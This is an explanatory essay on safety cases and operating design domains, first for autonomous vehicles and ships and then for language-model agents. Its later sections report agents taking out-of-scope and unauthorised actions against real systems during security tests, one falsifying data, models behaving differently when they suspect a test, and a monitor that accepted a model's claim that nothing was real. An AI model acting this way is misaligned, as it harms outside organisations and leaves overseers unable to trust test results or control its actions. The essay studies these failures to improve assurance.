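The domain here is the filter's, not the policy's. The corners were new to the policy in both conditions, which probably explains why it crashed so often even with good grip. The unfiltered lap time comes from the 15 laps the car completed without crashing, which may have been on the easier parts of the test, so it isn't a fair baseline for measuring how much the filters slow the car.

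Outside the domain, the same policy crashed in all of its laps, a sixth of them or none, depending on the filter. The failure rate outside the domain in the total-risk formula is therefore a property of the whole vehicle, and testing the policy alone could greatly overstate it.

The modulated filter was as safe as the conservative one, and faster by 1.2 seconds a lap inside the domain and 0.5 seconds outside. The permissive filter crashed ten times and the modulated filter never did, a difference too large to be chance. But 60 laps without a crash only support an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the crash rate, even if the laps were independent, and all of them came from one policy on three tracks. Borquez and Fisac call the results preliminary.

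The autoencoder cannot observe friction. It reacted to the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low friction happened to be most dangerous there. On a slippery patch in a familiar gentle bend, the filter would probably have stayed permissive. The conservative filter doesn't depend on this coincidence because it keeps its margin everywhere.

### A ship that changes its controller

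In *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026), a simulated autonomous ship changes its controller while under way. The method, SAVE, describes the surroundings as a set of situations, such as "no vessels of type A, few of type B, collision possible soon". Tests before deployment give the probability that each situation leads to another or to a failure. During the voyage, the method updates these probabilities and calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations.

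If the chance exceeds a limit, the method blocks the worst situation, so the ship makes an emergency stop instead of continuing. It then recalculates, and may block up to four situations. The researchers created 20 variants with random disturbances, representing events such as another vessel speeding up. The adapted controller met all requirements in 14 variants, while a fixed controller violated at least one requirement in every variant.

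The requirements were lax. One allowed a probability of up to 99 per cent that the ship would run out of time to react, and the other allowed a probability of up to 95 per cent of a near-collision. The study therefore shows that the calculation can find a controller that meets the requirements, but not that the ship would be safe.

Blocking a situation in the model also assumes that the ship can stop in time. The disturbances changed the probabilities of moving between listed situations, so the tests included no entirely new kind of situation. The ship also has to detect other vessels, classify them correctly and judge their distance before it can adapt. If it detects a change only after several close encounters, the updated probabilities may come too late.

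### How good driving can hide a late alarm

A policy that handles the water well can make a poor monitor look good. Here are two invented vehicles with the same fallback:

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Excursions detected in time (d) | 20% | 90% |
| Failure rate of the fallback (g) | 2% | 2% |
| Policy's failure rate in shallow water (u) | 10% | 80% |
| Vehicle's failure rate in shallow water | 8.4% | 9.8% |
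| Policy's failure rate on ice (u) | 80% | 80% |
| Vehicle's failure rate on ice | 64.4% | 9.8% |

Vehicle A looks slightly safer than vehicle B on the flooded track, although its monitor misses four out of five excursions. On ice, A's policy no longer compensates for the excursions its monitor misses, and A fails more than six times as often as B. The example assumes that each monitor detects ice as often as water.

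The racing results could be misread in a similar way. The car had no means of detecting the loss of grip, but someone who knew only that the modulated filter had completed all 60 slippery laps might conclude that the car had detected it.

To avoid this mistake, the engineer should record when the alarm went off in every run, including those where the vehicle stopped safely. She can then replay each run, as Haider and colleagues did, to find the last moment at which the fallback would still have worked. An alarm after that moment counts as a detection failure even if nothing went wrong. She could also repeat some runs on the closed track with a policy known to drive through water at full speed, so that only the monitor and the fallback can stop the vehicle.

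## Where the results belong in the assurance argument

The safety team has to decide where to enter the results from the flooded track in the safety case. A result may be irrelevant to one claim but the main evidence for another, so the team first needs to set out the argument's claims and what supports each one.

### An argument for a small wheeled vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, present AMLAS-RL, a method for building such an argument while developing the policy. It adapts AMLAS, an older method for components that learn from labelled examples. Each of its six stages supplies evidence and one piece of the argument:

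1. Scoping: the team describes the vehicle and its operating environment and decides which safety requirements the policy has to meet.
2. Requirements: the team puts these into terms that engineers can train and test for.
3. Data management: the team plans what the policy will experience in training and how to test it.
4. Learning: developers design the reward, train candidate policies and choose the best one.
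5. Verification: a separate team tests that policy.
6. Deployment: the team tests the policy as part of the complete vehicle and logs its errors.

The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out. The area contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the goods, all in random positions. The vehicle must reach the goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions.

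The data stage changes most from the original method. A policy trained by reinforcement learning creates its own data by acting, so the team has no fixed data set to inspect. Instead, the team checks that the simulator reproduces the vehicle's motion and covers the operating environment. The verification team also writes its test plan at this stage and keeps it from the developers.

The developers ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran another 500, plus 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

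| | Requirement | Developers, random | Verifiers, random | Verifiers, near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy misses two of the three requirements when it starts near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage.

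The results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Both 57.6 per cent in 250 trials and 60.8 per cent in 500 trials are within one standard error of 60 per cent, so neither result establishes whether the policy meets the first requirement. The second requirement limits the time in every mission, but the reported result is an average. Many missions could take more than 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. This average rose by half near the obstacle, which is a clearer warning.

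### Four uses for an outside result

The trials near the obstacle were inside the domain, because objects may start in any free position. Suppose an out-of-domain test adds a second obstacle and the vehicle crashes in 30 per cent of missions.

If second obstacles can appear in use, the result is evidence for a claim about excursions. It helps to estimate the failure rate outside the design domain and shows how much the vehicle will depend on its monitor and fallback. The result fits best in the deployment stage and in the safety case for the whole vehicle, where Stage 7 of the SACE guidance deals with excursions.

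A test result from outside the domain can also help check the boundary the team chose during scoping. Suppose the vehicle limited to 40 km/h steers well at 40 but leaves its lane at 42. The maker then has almost no margin for a speed sensor that reads slightly low, and should either improve the policy or lower the limit. Leaving the lane at 70 km/h would not raise this concern. If the vehicle instead does well at 45 km/h, the maker might extend the domain. The tests at 45 km/h would then become in-domain evidence, provided they match how people will use the vehicle.

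The result may be a defeater of an in-domain claim if whatever caused the crashes could also cause them with a single obstacle. For example, the policy might lose track of the obstacle whenever the vehicle is close to an unsafe zone, and the second obstacle may only have made the vehicle pass close to more zones.

Finally, developers can use the result to choose between candidate policies during the learning stage. This requires much less evidence than a safety claim does. If two candidates score equally in every in-domain test, developers can choose the one that is probably better outside the domain, provided that excursions sometimes happen. They don't have to infer anything about the failure rate inside the domain.

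### Defeaters and how to answer them

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby give defeaters a central role in assurance arguments. They ask for a plain-language explanation of why the system has the properties its makers claim, and a systematic search for reasons to doubt that explanation. The goal is indefeasibility, which roughly means that nobody can think of new information that would change the decision. The finished case also records the defeaters that its authors have answered, so the flooded-track result stays in the case even if it turns out not to matter.

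Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) apply this to autonomous systems in a set of argument templates written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. They distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim without being reasons to believe the opposite.

Suppose the claim is that the delivery vehicle stops for crossing traffic at dry junctions. If the engineer covers the stop line on a dry track and the vehicle drives through, that result is a rebutting defeater. If she notices that every junction on the test track had fresh paint, that is an undercutting defeater, because it is unknown whether the vehicle stops where the paint has worn away. The failure at the flooded junction is at most an undercutting defeater, because the claim covers only dry junctions.

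AMLAS-RL's example contains a small undercutting defeater. The printed reward formula subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so it would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. This is probably a slip in the formula, because the trained vehicle mostly avoids the obstacle. Someone could check this in minutes by reading the code.

Other defeaters take more work. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team has to defeat a defeater, mitigate it or accept it as a residual doubt. For the suspicion that the policy relies on painted lines, the options could be:

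- to defeat it by covering the lines on a dry track and showing that the vehicle still stops for traffic;
- to mitigate it by adding a rule that stops the vehicle at every junction on its map, or by limiting the domain to roads whose lines someone inspects;
- to accept it by showing that worn lines are so rare that the added risk is tolerable.

The last option is easy to abuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day. The evidence has a defeater, which the paper assumes is minor for the sake of the example and ignores when weighing the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this for minor doubts but leave practitioners to set the thresholds, so a maker in a hurry could declare almost any doubt minor.

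One protection is to have someone write a counter-case, an argument that the vehicle is unsafe. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends this to reduce confirmation bias. The writer would probably start with the flooded track, because it has the most failures. They would then have to explain what those failures show about the vehicle's safety on dry roads, which is the step the safety team and the project manager disagree about.

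Converting all the doubts into a single number is difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a pattern that combines confidence from a statistical test with the doubt left by defeaters, but they call the method of combining them a research topic. In practice, teams often work on each defeater until they judge that it no longer matters.

### Two faulty arguments, and how to repair them

The first faulty argument infers safety inside the domain from success outside it:

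1. The policy passed its tests in water.
2. Driving in water is harder than driving on dry roads.
3. A policy that is safe in harder conditions is safe in easier ones.
4. Therefore, the policy is safe on dry roads.

The robot experiments gave reasons to doubt both the second premise and the third.

A repaired version uses the wet runs to remove one particular doubt:

1. Dry-road tests that match actual use put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent.
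2. One reason to doubt this limit is that the policy may stop for painted lines rather than for traffic.
3. When water hid the lines, the policy stopped for crossing traffic and drove on when the junction was clear.
4. Therefore, reliance on painted lines is no longer a good reason to doubt the limit.

The clear junction matters because a policy that stops whenever it sees water would also have stopped when there was traffic. The claim still rests on the in-domain evidence, and other doubts may remain.

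The second faulty argument infers danger inside the domain from failure outside it. People usually state only its first and last lines, but it needs the two in between:

1. The policy failed in water.
2. The cause of the failure is also present on dry roads.
3. It is common enough there to push the failure rate above the permitted limit.
4. Therefore, the policy is unsafe on dry roads.

If the vehicle braked in time but slid through the junction, the cause was poor grip, and the second premise is false for clean, dry asphalt. If the cause was a hidden line, whether the third premise holds still depends on how common worn lines are.

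Here is a version that works:

1. The policy failed in water that hid the stop line.
2. Reliance on the line would explain this, and would also cause failures at dry junctions with worn lines.
3. Such junctions are inside the domain, and the dry-road tests included none.
4. Therefore, the in-domain claim has an open defeater until someone answers it.

The new conclusion means that the maker has work to do before claiming that the policy is safe, but it doesn't imply that the policy is unsafe. This is reasonable because the maker has to justify the safety claim.

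### Why not leave the outside results out?

The project manager could argue that the maker restricted the vehicle to dry roads because the policy can't handle everything, so a failure in a flood confirms that the restriction was sensible. The conditions outside a domain are also endless, so anyone who wants to block a vehicle can make the test harsher until the vehicle fails. If every such failure counted against the dry-road claim, no policy would ever be acceptable, and makers would learn not to run the tests. Thousands of dry runs are also better evidence about dry roads than any number of wet ones.

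I think most of this is correct.

Most failures outside the design domain should probably leave the claim about in-domain safety unchanged. But the argument for excluding these results from the safety case relies on the vehicle staying inside its domain, and the results are still needed to assess the claims about what happens when it leaves.

The dry-road claim depends on an assumption as well as a count of successful runs. The team tested 30 junctions, but the vehicle will meet thousands. Applying the results to the rest means assuming that the policy stops because of traffic, which any junction can have, and not because of something peculiar to the test track. A wet-road test can cast doubt on that assumption even though the claim concerns dry roads.

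There is no end to the harsh tests a team could run, but the team can limit which failures count against the argument. Under one rule, an outside failure is a defeater of an in-domain claim only if someone can name a condition inside the domain where the same cause could operate. A vehicle missing a hidden stop line would count, because stop lines can also be hidden inside the domain, but a vehicle stalling in half a metre of water because its motor floods would not. The rule will miss some real faults, since nobody may think of the right condition, but it keeps the list of defeaters short enough to answer.

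### Two policies with the same dry-road record

Suppose policies A and B learned from the same recordings and each completed 3,000 runs on dry roads without a failure. At the flooded junction, A stops for traffic and B drives through without stopping.

| Claim | How A and B compare |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below 0.1% on the tested mix of dry roads | Equal |
| The training recordings meet the data requirements | Equal |
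| The brakes can stop the vehicle in time on dry asphalt | Equal |
| The policy stops because of crossing traffic | B has an open defeater |
| The vehicle copes if it enters shallow water | A has some support, B has evidence against it |
| The monitor and fallback are good enough | B needs a much better monitor |

The weaker result calls for more in-domain tests of B. The engineer can find them by listing what the water changed and looking for dry-road conditions that share each feature. With invented shares of junctions, her list might be:

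| What the water did | Dry-road counterpart | Share of junctions | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid the stop line | Worn line | 0.1% | 30 |
| Hid the kerb | Fallen leaves | 0.3% | 90 |
| Caused reflections | Low sun on smooth asphalt | 0.5% | 150 |
| Reduced the grip | Loose gravel | 1% | 300 |

The last column gives the number of failure-free runs needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that each condition adds no more than about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. After n failure-free runs, the upper limit on a condition's failure rate is about 3/n, so a condition with share s needs n = 3s/0.0001. Rare conditions need few runs, so the whole list takes 570, far fewer than the original 3,000. She should add some runs that combine features, such as a worn line in low sun, because the water changed everything at once.

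If B fails several of the runs with a worn line, the team has found a fault inside the domain. If B passes everything, its dry-road claim is again about as well supported as A's. B would still be worse in an excursion, so the maker would need another reason to prefer it. Ideally, the team should run the same tests on A, because stopping at one flooded junction doesn't show that it handles gravel.

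### After retraining or a change of architecture

The maker might try to repair B by training it on wet roads, but the 3,000 dry runs tested the policy as it was before that training. Applying their results to the retrained policy would require what Bloomfield and colleagues call substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Substitution needs a side claim that the two are equivalent, and an equal score on dry roads doesn't establish this. Retraining can also make a policy worse at something it used to do well.

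A new architecture makes equivalence even less plausible, because the form of the function changes too. The maker can reuse everything that doesn't depend on the learned function, including the safety requirements, the list of hazards, the test plans and the brake measurements. The maker can also use old failures as a list of things to test again.

The hidden verification plan loses some of its value too. Once AMLAS-RL's developers learn that their vehicle did badly near the obstacle, they can add more starts near it to the training. Passing the same trials afterwards would show they had fixed that problem, but would give little evidence about weaknesses nobody has looked for. The verification team would need new tests that the developers haven't seen.

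Adding a rule-based guard to an unchanged network preserves more of the evidence. The engineer can replay the commands from the 3,000 dry runs and check when the guard would have intervened. If it would not have intervened in a run, the vehicle would have behaved the same way with the guard fitted, so she only has to repeat the other runs.

### What regulators and standards require

The most detailed requirements for evidence inside the domain come from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with guidance for its Level 1 and Level 2 machine-learning applications, which exclude the most autonomous systems. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains EASA's requirement for domain coverage. The test data must be complete, meaning they span the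 combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative, meaning they follow the distribution the developer has prescribed for the domain.

Under EASA's objective LM-16, the expected measure of completeness is coverage of every pair of parameter values. Suppose the delivery vehicle's domain has five bands of slope, four of load and four of speed. A full grid has 80 combinations, but 20 well-chosen runs can include every pair. The 60 combinations left out may include the dangerous one, which has the steepest slope, the heaviest load and the highest speed.

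EASA sets no numerical threshold for representativeness. Stefani and colleagues propose one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the observed shares Q are from the target shares P:

D = Σ P × ln(P/Q)

They rate values below 0.05 as excellent and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good, and stress that these are not regulatory limits. Suppose the target is 70 per cent straight road, 29 per cent junctions and 1 per cent gravel, but the data contain 70 per cent straight road, 30 per cent junctions and no gravel. Their method gives an empty category a share of one in a million, so D is about 0.08, and the data would be rated good despite having no gravel runs. This is one reason to check completeness as well, as their procedure does in its second step.

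Both checks concern data inside the domain, so 10,000 runs through flooded junctions would not improve coverage. The method for demonstrating coverage is unsettled. Stefani and colleagues found that the chi-squared test, which EASA names as one option, is unsuitable for very large data sets.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing an object in glare. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and requires the maker to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, known or unknown, to an acceptable level. An out-of-domain test can help by revealing a hazard that also exists inside the domain. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this work to AI components and calls for an assurance argument about their safety. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety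 case that must also address departures from the domain. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of an approach that sets objectives without prescribing exactly how to meet them.

The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle standards forum adopted the first global framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026 (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The framework has two parts with much the same technical content. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to implement (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and EU members.

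The binding part is still a draft. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the contracting parties have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Both parts require the maker to show, through a safety case, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An authority or assessor reviews the case, and the maker must report significant safety events once vehicles are in service. The rules also cover fallback and the transfer of control to a person, which matter most at the boundary of the design domain. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the maker may be able to deploy in a new town without changing the domain if it has considered the local conditions, but different traffic laws would require an amended safety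 case.

Assessors may also run their own tests to confirm the claims in the safety case. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow these tests within the domain, at its boundary or outside it. If the final guidance keeps that wording, an assessor could flood the delivery vehicle's test track even if the project manager considers the result irrelevant.

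## Language-model agents, whose design domain is rarely written down

The safety team could call the flooded junction out-of-domain because a document limited the delivery vehicle to dry roads. Suppose the same company also uses an agent to fix faults in its route-planning software. The agent is a language model, a network trained to continue text, connected to tools so that it can read files, run programs and react to the results. It is a learned policy because it maps everything it has read so far to its next action. But the company bought it as a general-purpose product, and nobody has stated the conditions in which it is meant to work safely.

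### A boundary the agent can cross by itself

If the safety team wrote a domain for the agent, it might look like this beside the vehicle's:

| | Delivery vehicle | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Dry public roads | The route-planning code and a test server |
| Task | Drive from the depot to an address | Repair faults that engineers have reported |
| Permitted actions | Any legal manoeuvre up to 40 km/h | Change code in one folder, contact nobody outside |
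| Safeguards | Water sensor, safe stop | Monitor, approval before release |

Most of the agent's limits describe what it may do, while the vehicle's most important limits describe its surroundings. The agent's limits are spread across instructions, access rights and safeguards that different people control. An engineer can change the agent's design domain by adding a sentence to its instructions or giving it a new password.

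The agent can leave its design domain through its own actions, for example by using a password it finds in a settings file, whereas the vehicle can leave its domain because it starts to rain. When the agent's own action takes it outside, leaving the domain is itself the failure. This complicates the formula for total risk, which weights the failure rate outside the domain by the share of use that occurs there. Weather records help to estimate that share for the vehicle, but the agent's share depends on its policy, so replacing the model can change it immediately.

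However, engineers can often enforce the agent's boundary, for example by disconnecting a test server from the internet, whereas they can't control conditions such as rain.

Instructions often leave part of the boundary unwritten. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI had intended the simulated network to be the boundary,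 and it lists the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause.

### A proposed design domain for agents

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues apply the design domain to language-model agents. They define it as a certified subset of all the world states the agent could reach. Three of the domain's dimensions are familiar from vehicles: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as the time of day. They add governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy.

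Inside the domain, the agent also has an "autonomy envelope":

E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H)

Here ŵ is the system's estimate of the current state of the world, L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may continue before the next check. The agent may act only within its domain, and the envelope determines how freely it may act there. On the test server, the coding agent might work for eight hours between checks with every tool available. On the server that guides vehicles, it might only propose changes, one at a time.

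Their main example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. One check compares its plan with the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. Another uses the estimated state of the building to decide whether the robot is in its domain. It removes a room that is closed for a clinical procedure and imposes a speed limit in a dim corridor. During the visit, a control system limits the robot's speed and force. Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check could do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. If the three checks succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

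P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

With 0.99 for each, the robot is safe with a probability of at least 0.97, even if the failures are related.

They also respond to the objection that training could make the model safe without external checks. They consider training complementary and doubt that it could meet the demands of certification by itself. Another objection is that three checks take time, so they restrict the proposal to agents that plan slowly enough. They leave open the problem that a check would be perfectly safe but useless if it blocked every action.

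The proposal is a sketch, and its probabilities would be hard to measure because each step in an agent's run depends on the earlier ones. Replacing the model also means estimating the probabilities again. The scheme fits a robot in a building better than an agent on a network, because someone can survey a care home, but the states that an agent with internet access could reach have no obvious limit. The second check is also limited by the accuracy of ŵ.

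An assurance argument for an agent needs some statement of this kind. AISI defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context", so someone has to describe that context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes part of such a context. When staff use the company's flagship model internally with tools, OpenAI requires encryption, access controls and monitoring that alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply. It had explained in an earlier announcement that models with Astra's cyber abilities need safeguards during development as well as before release. These requirements work like limits in a design domain, but they cover the protection around the model and don't list the tasks or instructions for which it is safe.

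### Tests with the safeguards off

If the operating conditions include monitoring, a test without monitoring falls outside them, even if the task is ordinary. Such tests are useful because a safeguard that blocks every harmful action also hides how often the model attempts one.

In an example published on 28 September 2026, AISI gave models difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so nothing reached a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, programs that normally block this kind of activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with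 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5.

The result establishes that Astra can do this without anyone asking for it, and that the models differ under the same conditions. It does not give the rate in deployment, which is roughly

s × a × (1 − b)

where s is the share of real tasks that resemble the test, a is the share of those in which the model attempts an attack, and b is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. The test estimates only a. If s is one in 10,000 and b is 90 per cent, 29.2 per cent in the test becomes about three attacks per million tasks. If s is one in 100 and b is 50 per cent, it becomes about 1,500.

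The rate depends heavily on the instructions. In figures that OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they explicitly ruled it out. The clearer instruction cut the rate by a factor of 30. These figures may come from an earlier version of the test than the 29.2 per cent figure, or count attacks differently. The vehicle company should therefore test its coding agent with the instructions it will use in practice.

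OpenAI's own tests, also without the full set of safeguards, rank the two models the other way round:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: attacked out-of-scope software | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted out-of-scope service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI: tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI: caused an unintended outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

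OpenAI created the test with the planted service after July 2026, when its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The planted service belonged to the infrastructure around the exercise. OpenAI did not build training tasks to imitate this test, but its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. Astra may have learned to leave test infrastructure alone without learning to respect scope in general, much as the CoinRun policy learned to run right instead of fetching the coin. The published results can't confirm this, since the tests also differ in other ways. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted services is limited evidence about other tasks.

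A single factor also cannot convert rates without safeguards into rates with them. OpenAI repeated the workplace test with a policy that is normally present for users and tells the model when to ask for approval. Sol's rate fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, but Astra's fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times Astra's with it.

### Testing what a model is able to do

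Some tests without safeguards measure what a model can do instead of what it tends to do. In December 2026 AISI reported that two models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted weakness. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

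Twelve successes out of 12 put the success rate above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the set-up favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, no security team was responding, one Windows protection was disabled, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

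The same conditions make Sol's failure more informative, because a model that fails with these advantages will probably also fail without them. This argument from harder conditions to milder ones is more plausible for ability than it was for driving in water. But AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could all improve the results, so Sol's failure does not rule out success with that kind of help.

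### A policy that can recognise a test

A language-model agent may notice signs that it is being tested, such as a company website with no history or messages from colleagues that read like machine-written text, and it may act differently as a result. Being in a test is then a separate condition, one that never occurs in deployment. By contrast, a dry junction on a test track gives the delivery vehicle no sign that an engineer is watching.

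Testers call this evaluation awareness. If the model suspects a test in a share w of the runs, then

measured rate = w × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs it believes are real work and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the runs, the testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 5 per cent. If it suspects a test in 98 per cent of them, they measure 0.2 per cent. Repeating the same test would reduce the random error in these estimates but would not correct the bias.

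The effect is just as large when testing finds no failures. The delivery vehicle's 3,000 runs without a failure gave an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate. If an agent had the same record but recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests, only the other 300 would support a claim about its real work, and the limit would rise to 1 per cent.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. More recent rates are higher, though they come from different tests. When Apollo examined Astra for the OpenAI system card, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's highest reasoning effort, the rate was 50.6 per cent.

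In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra had shown so much awareness of being tested and the testing had lasted only three days.

These percentages count only the suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so the true rate of awareness may be higher.

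Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's September test, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If the model attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was, the 29.2 per cent figure would overstate the risk to real systems. But models also misjudge whether an environment is simulated. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, after the July incident, AISI's researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

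### Four tests that were connected to the internet

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents during security exercises. In August it found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. They ran without cyber safeguards, as is usual in such exercises. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations.

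The tests depended on the network being isolated. Once that proved false, they were no longer safe to run, and their results applied to different conditions from those in the plan. In Bensalem and colleagues' terms, ŵ, the description of the surroundings, was wrong, and a check that relied on it would have been wrong too.

Anthropic has changed its explanation since July. It first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model dismisses evidence that would lead it to stop, and partly to recklessness in pursuing a task. If a false description were the whole cause, correcting the network would resolve the doubt about deployment.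 But recklessness could also cause harm during authorised work, which would make it a defeater of a claim about ordinary use.

To look for causes, Anthropic restarted the models from saved points in the incidents and changed one piece of evidence at a time. One model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it:

| Change to the evidence | Continued to engage with the real site |
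|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit ban in the instructions | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining activity was reading pages without changing anything. This model responded to evidence about permission but not to further evidence about whether its surroundings were real. Mythos 5, which had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, responded differently. It generally continued when Anthropic made the evidence against this clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A warning that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

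Anthropic also replayed the three July incidents through its safeguards, which gives a rough idea of b. Its cyber classifiers would have stopped all three. A more general filter, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of those of an internal research model. A separate monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A monitor that shares a policy's mistake in this way is not an independent protection. When the monitor was not shown the model's reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

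Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic can't tell how much of their rates would carry over to real systems. The software that runs these simulations is also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce.

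### Replaying ordinary work

Testers can get closer to deployment conditions by starting from real tasks. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to its final turn, and had Sol and Astra each produce a new ending while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of Sol's endings (0.135 per cent) and 34 of Astra's (0.063 per cent), a difference too large to be due to chance.

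Sol's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 2.8 per cent of cases and Astra's in 9.6 per cent, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. When OpenAI excluded the cases in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. OpenAI also had a model guess which of two records was real, and it chose the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from perfect imitation.

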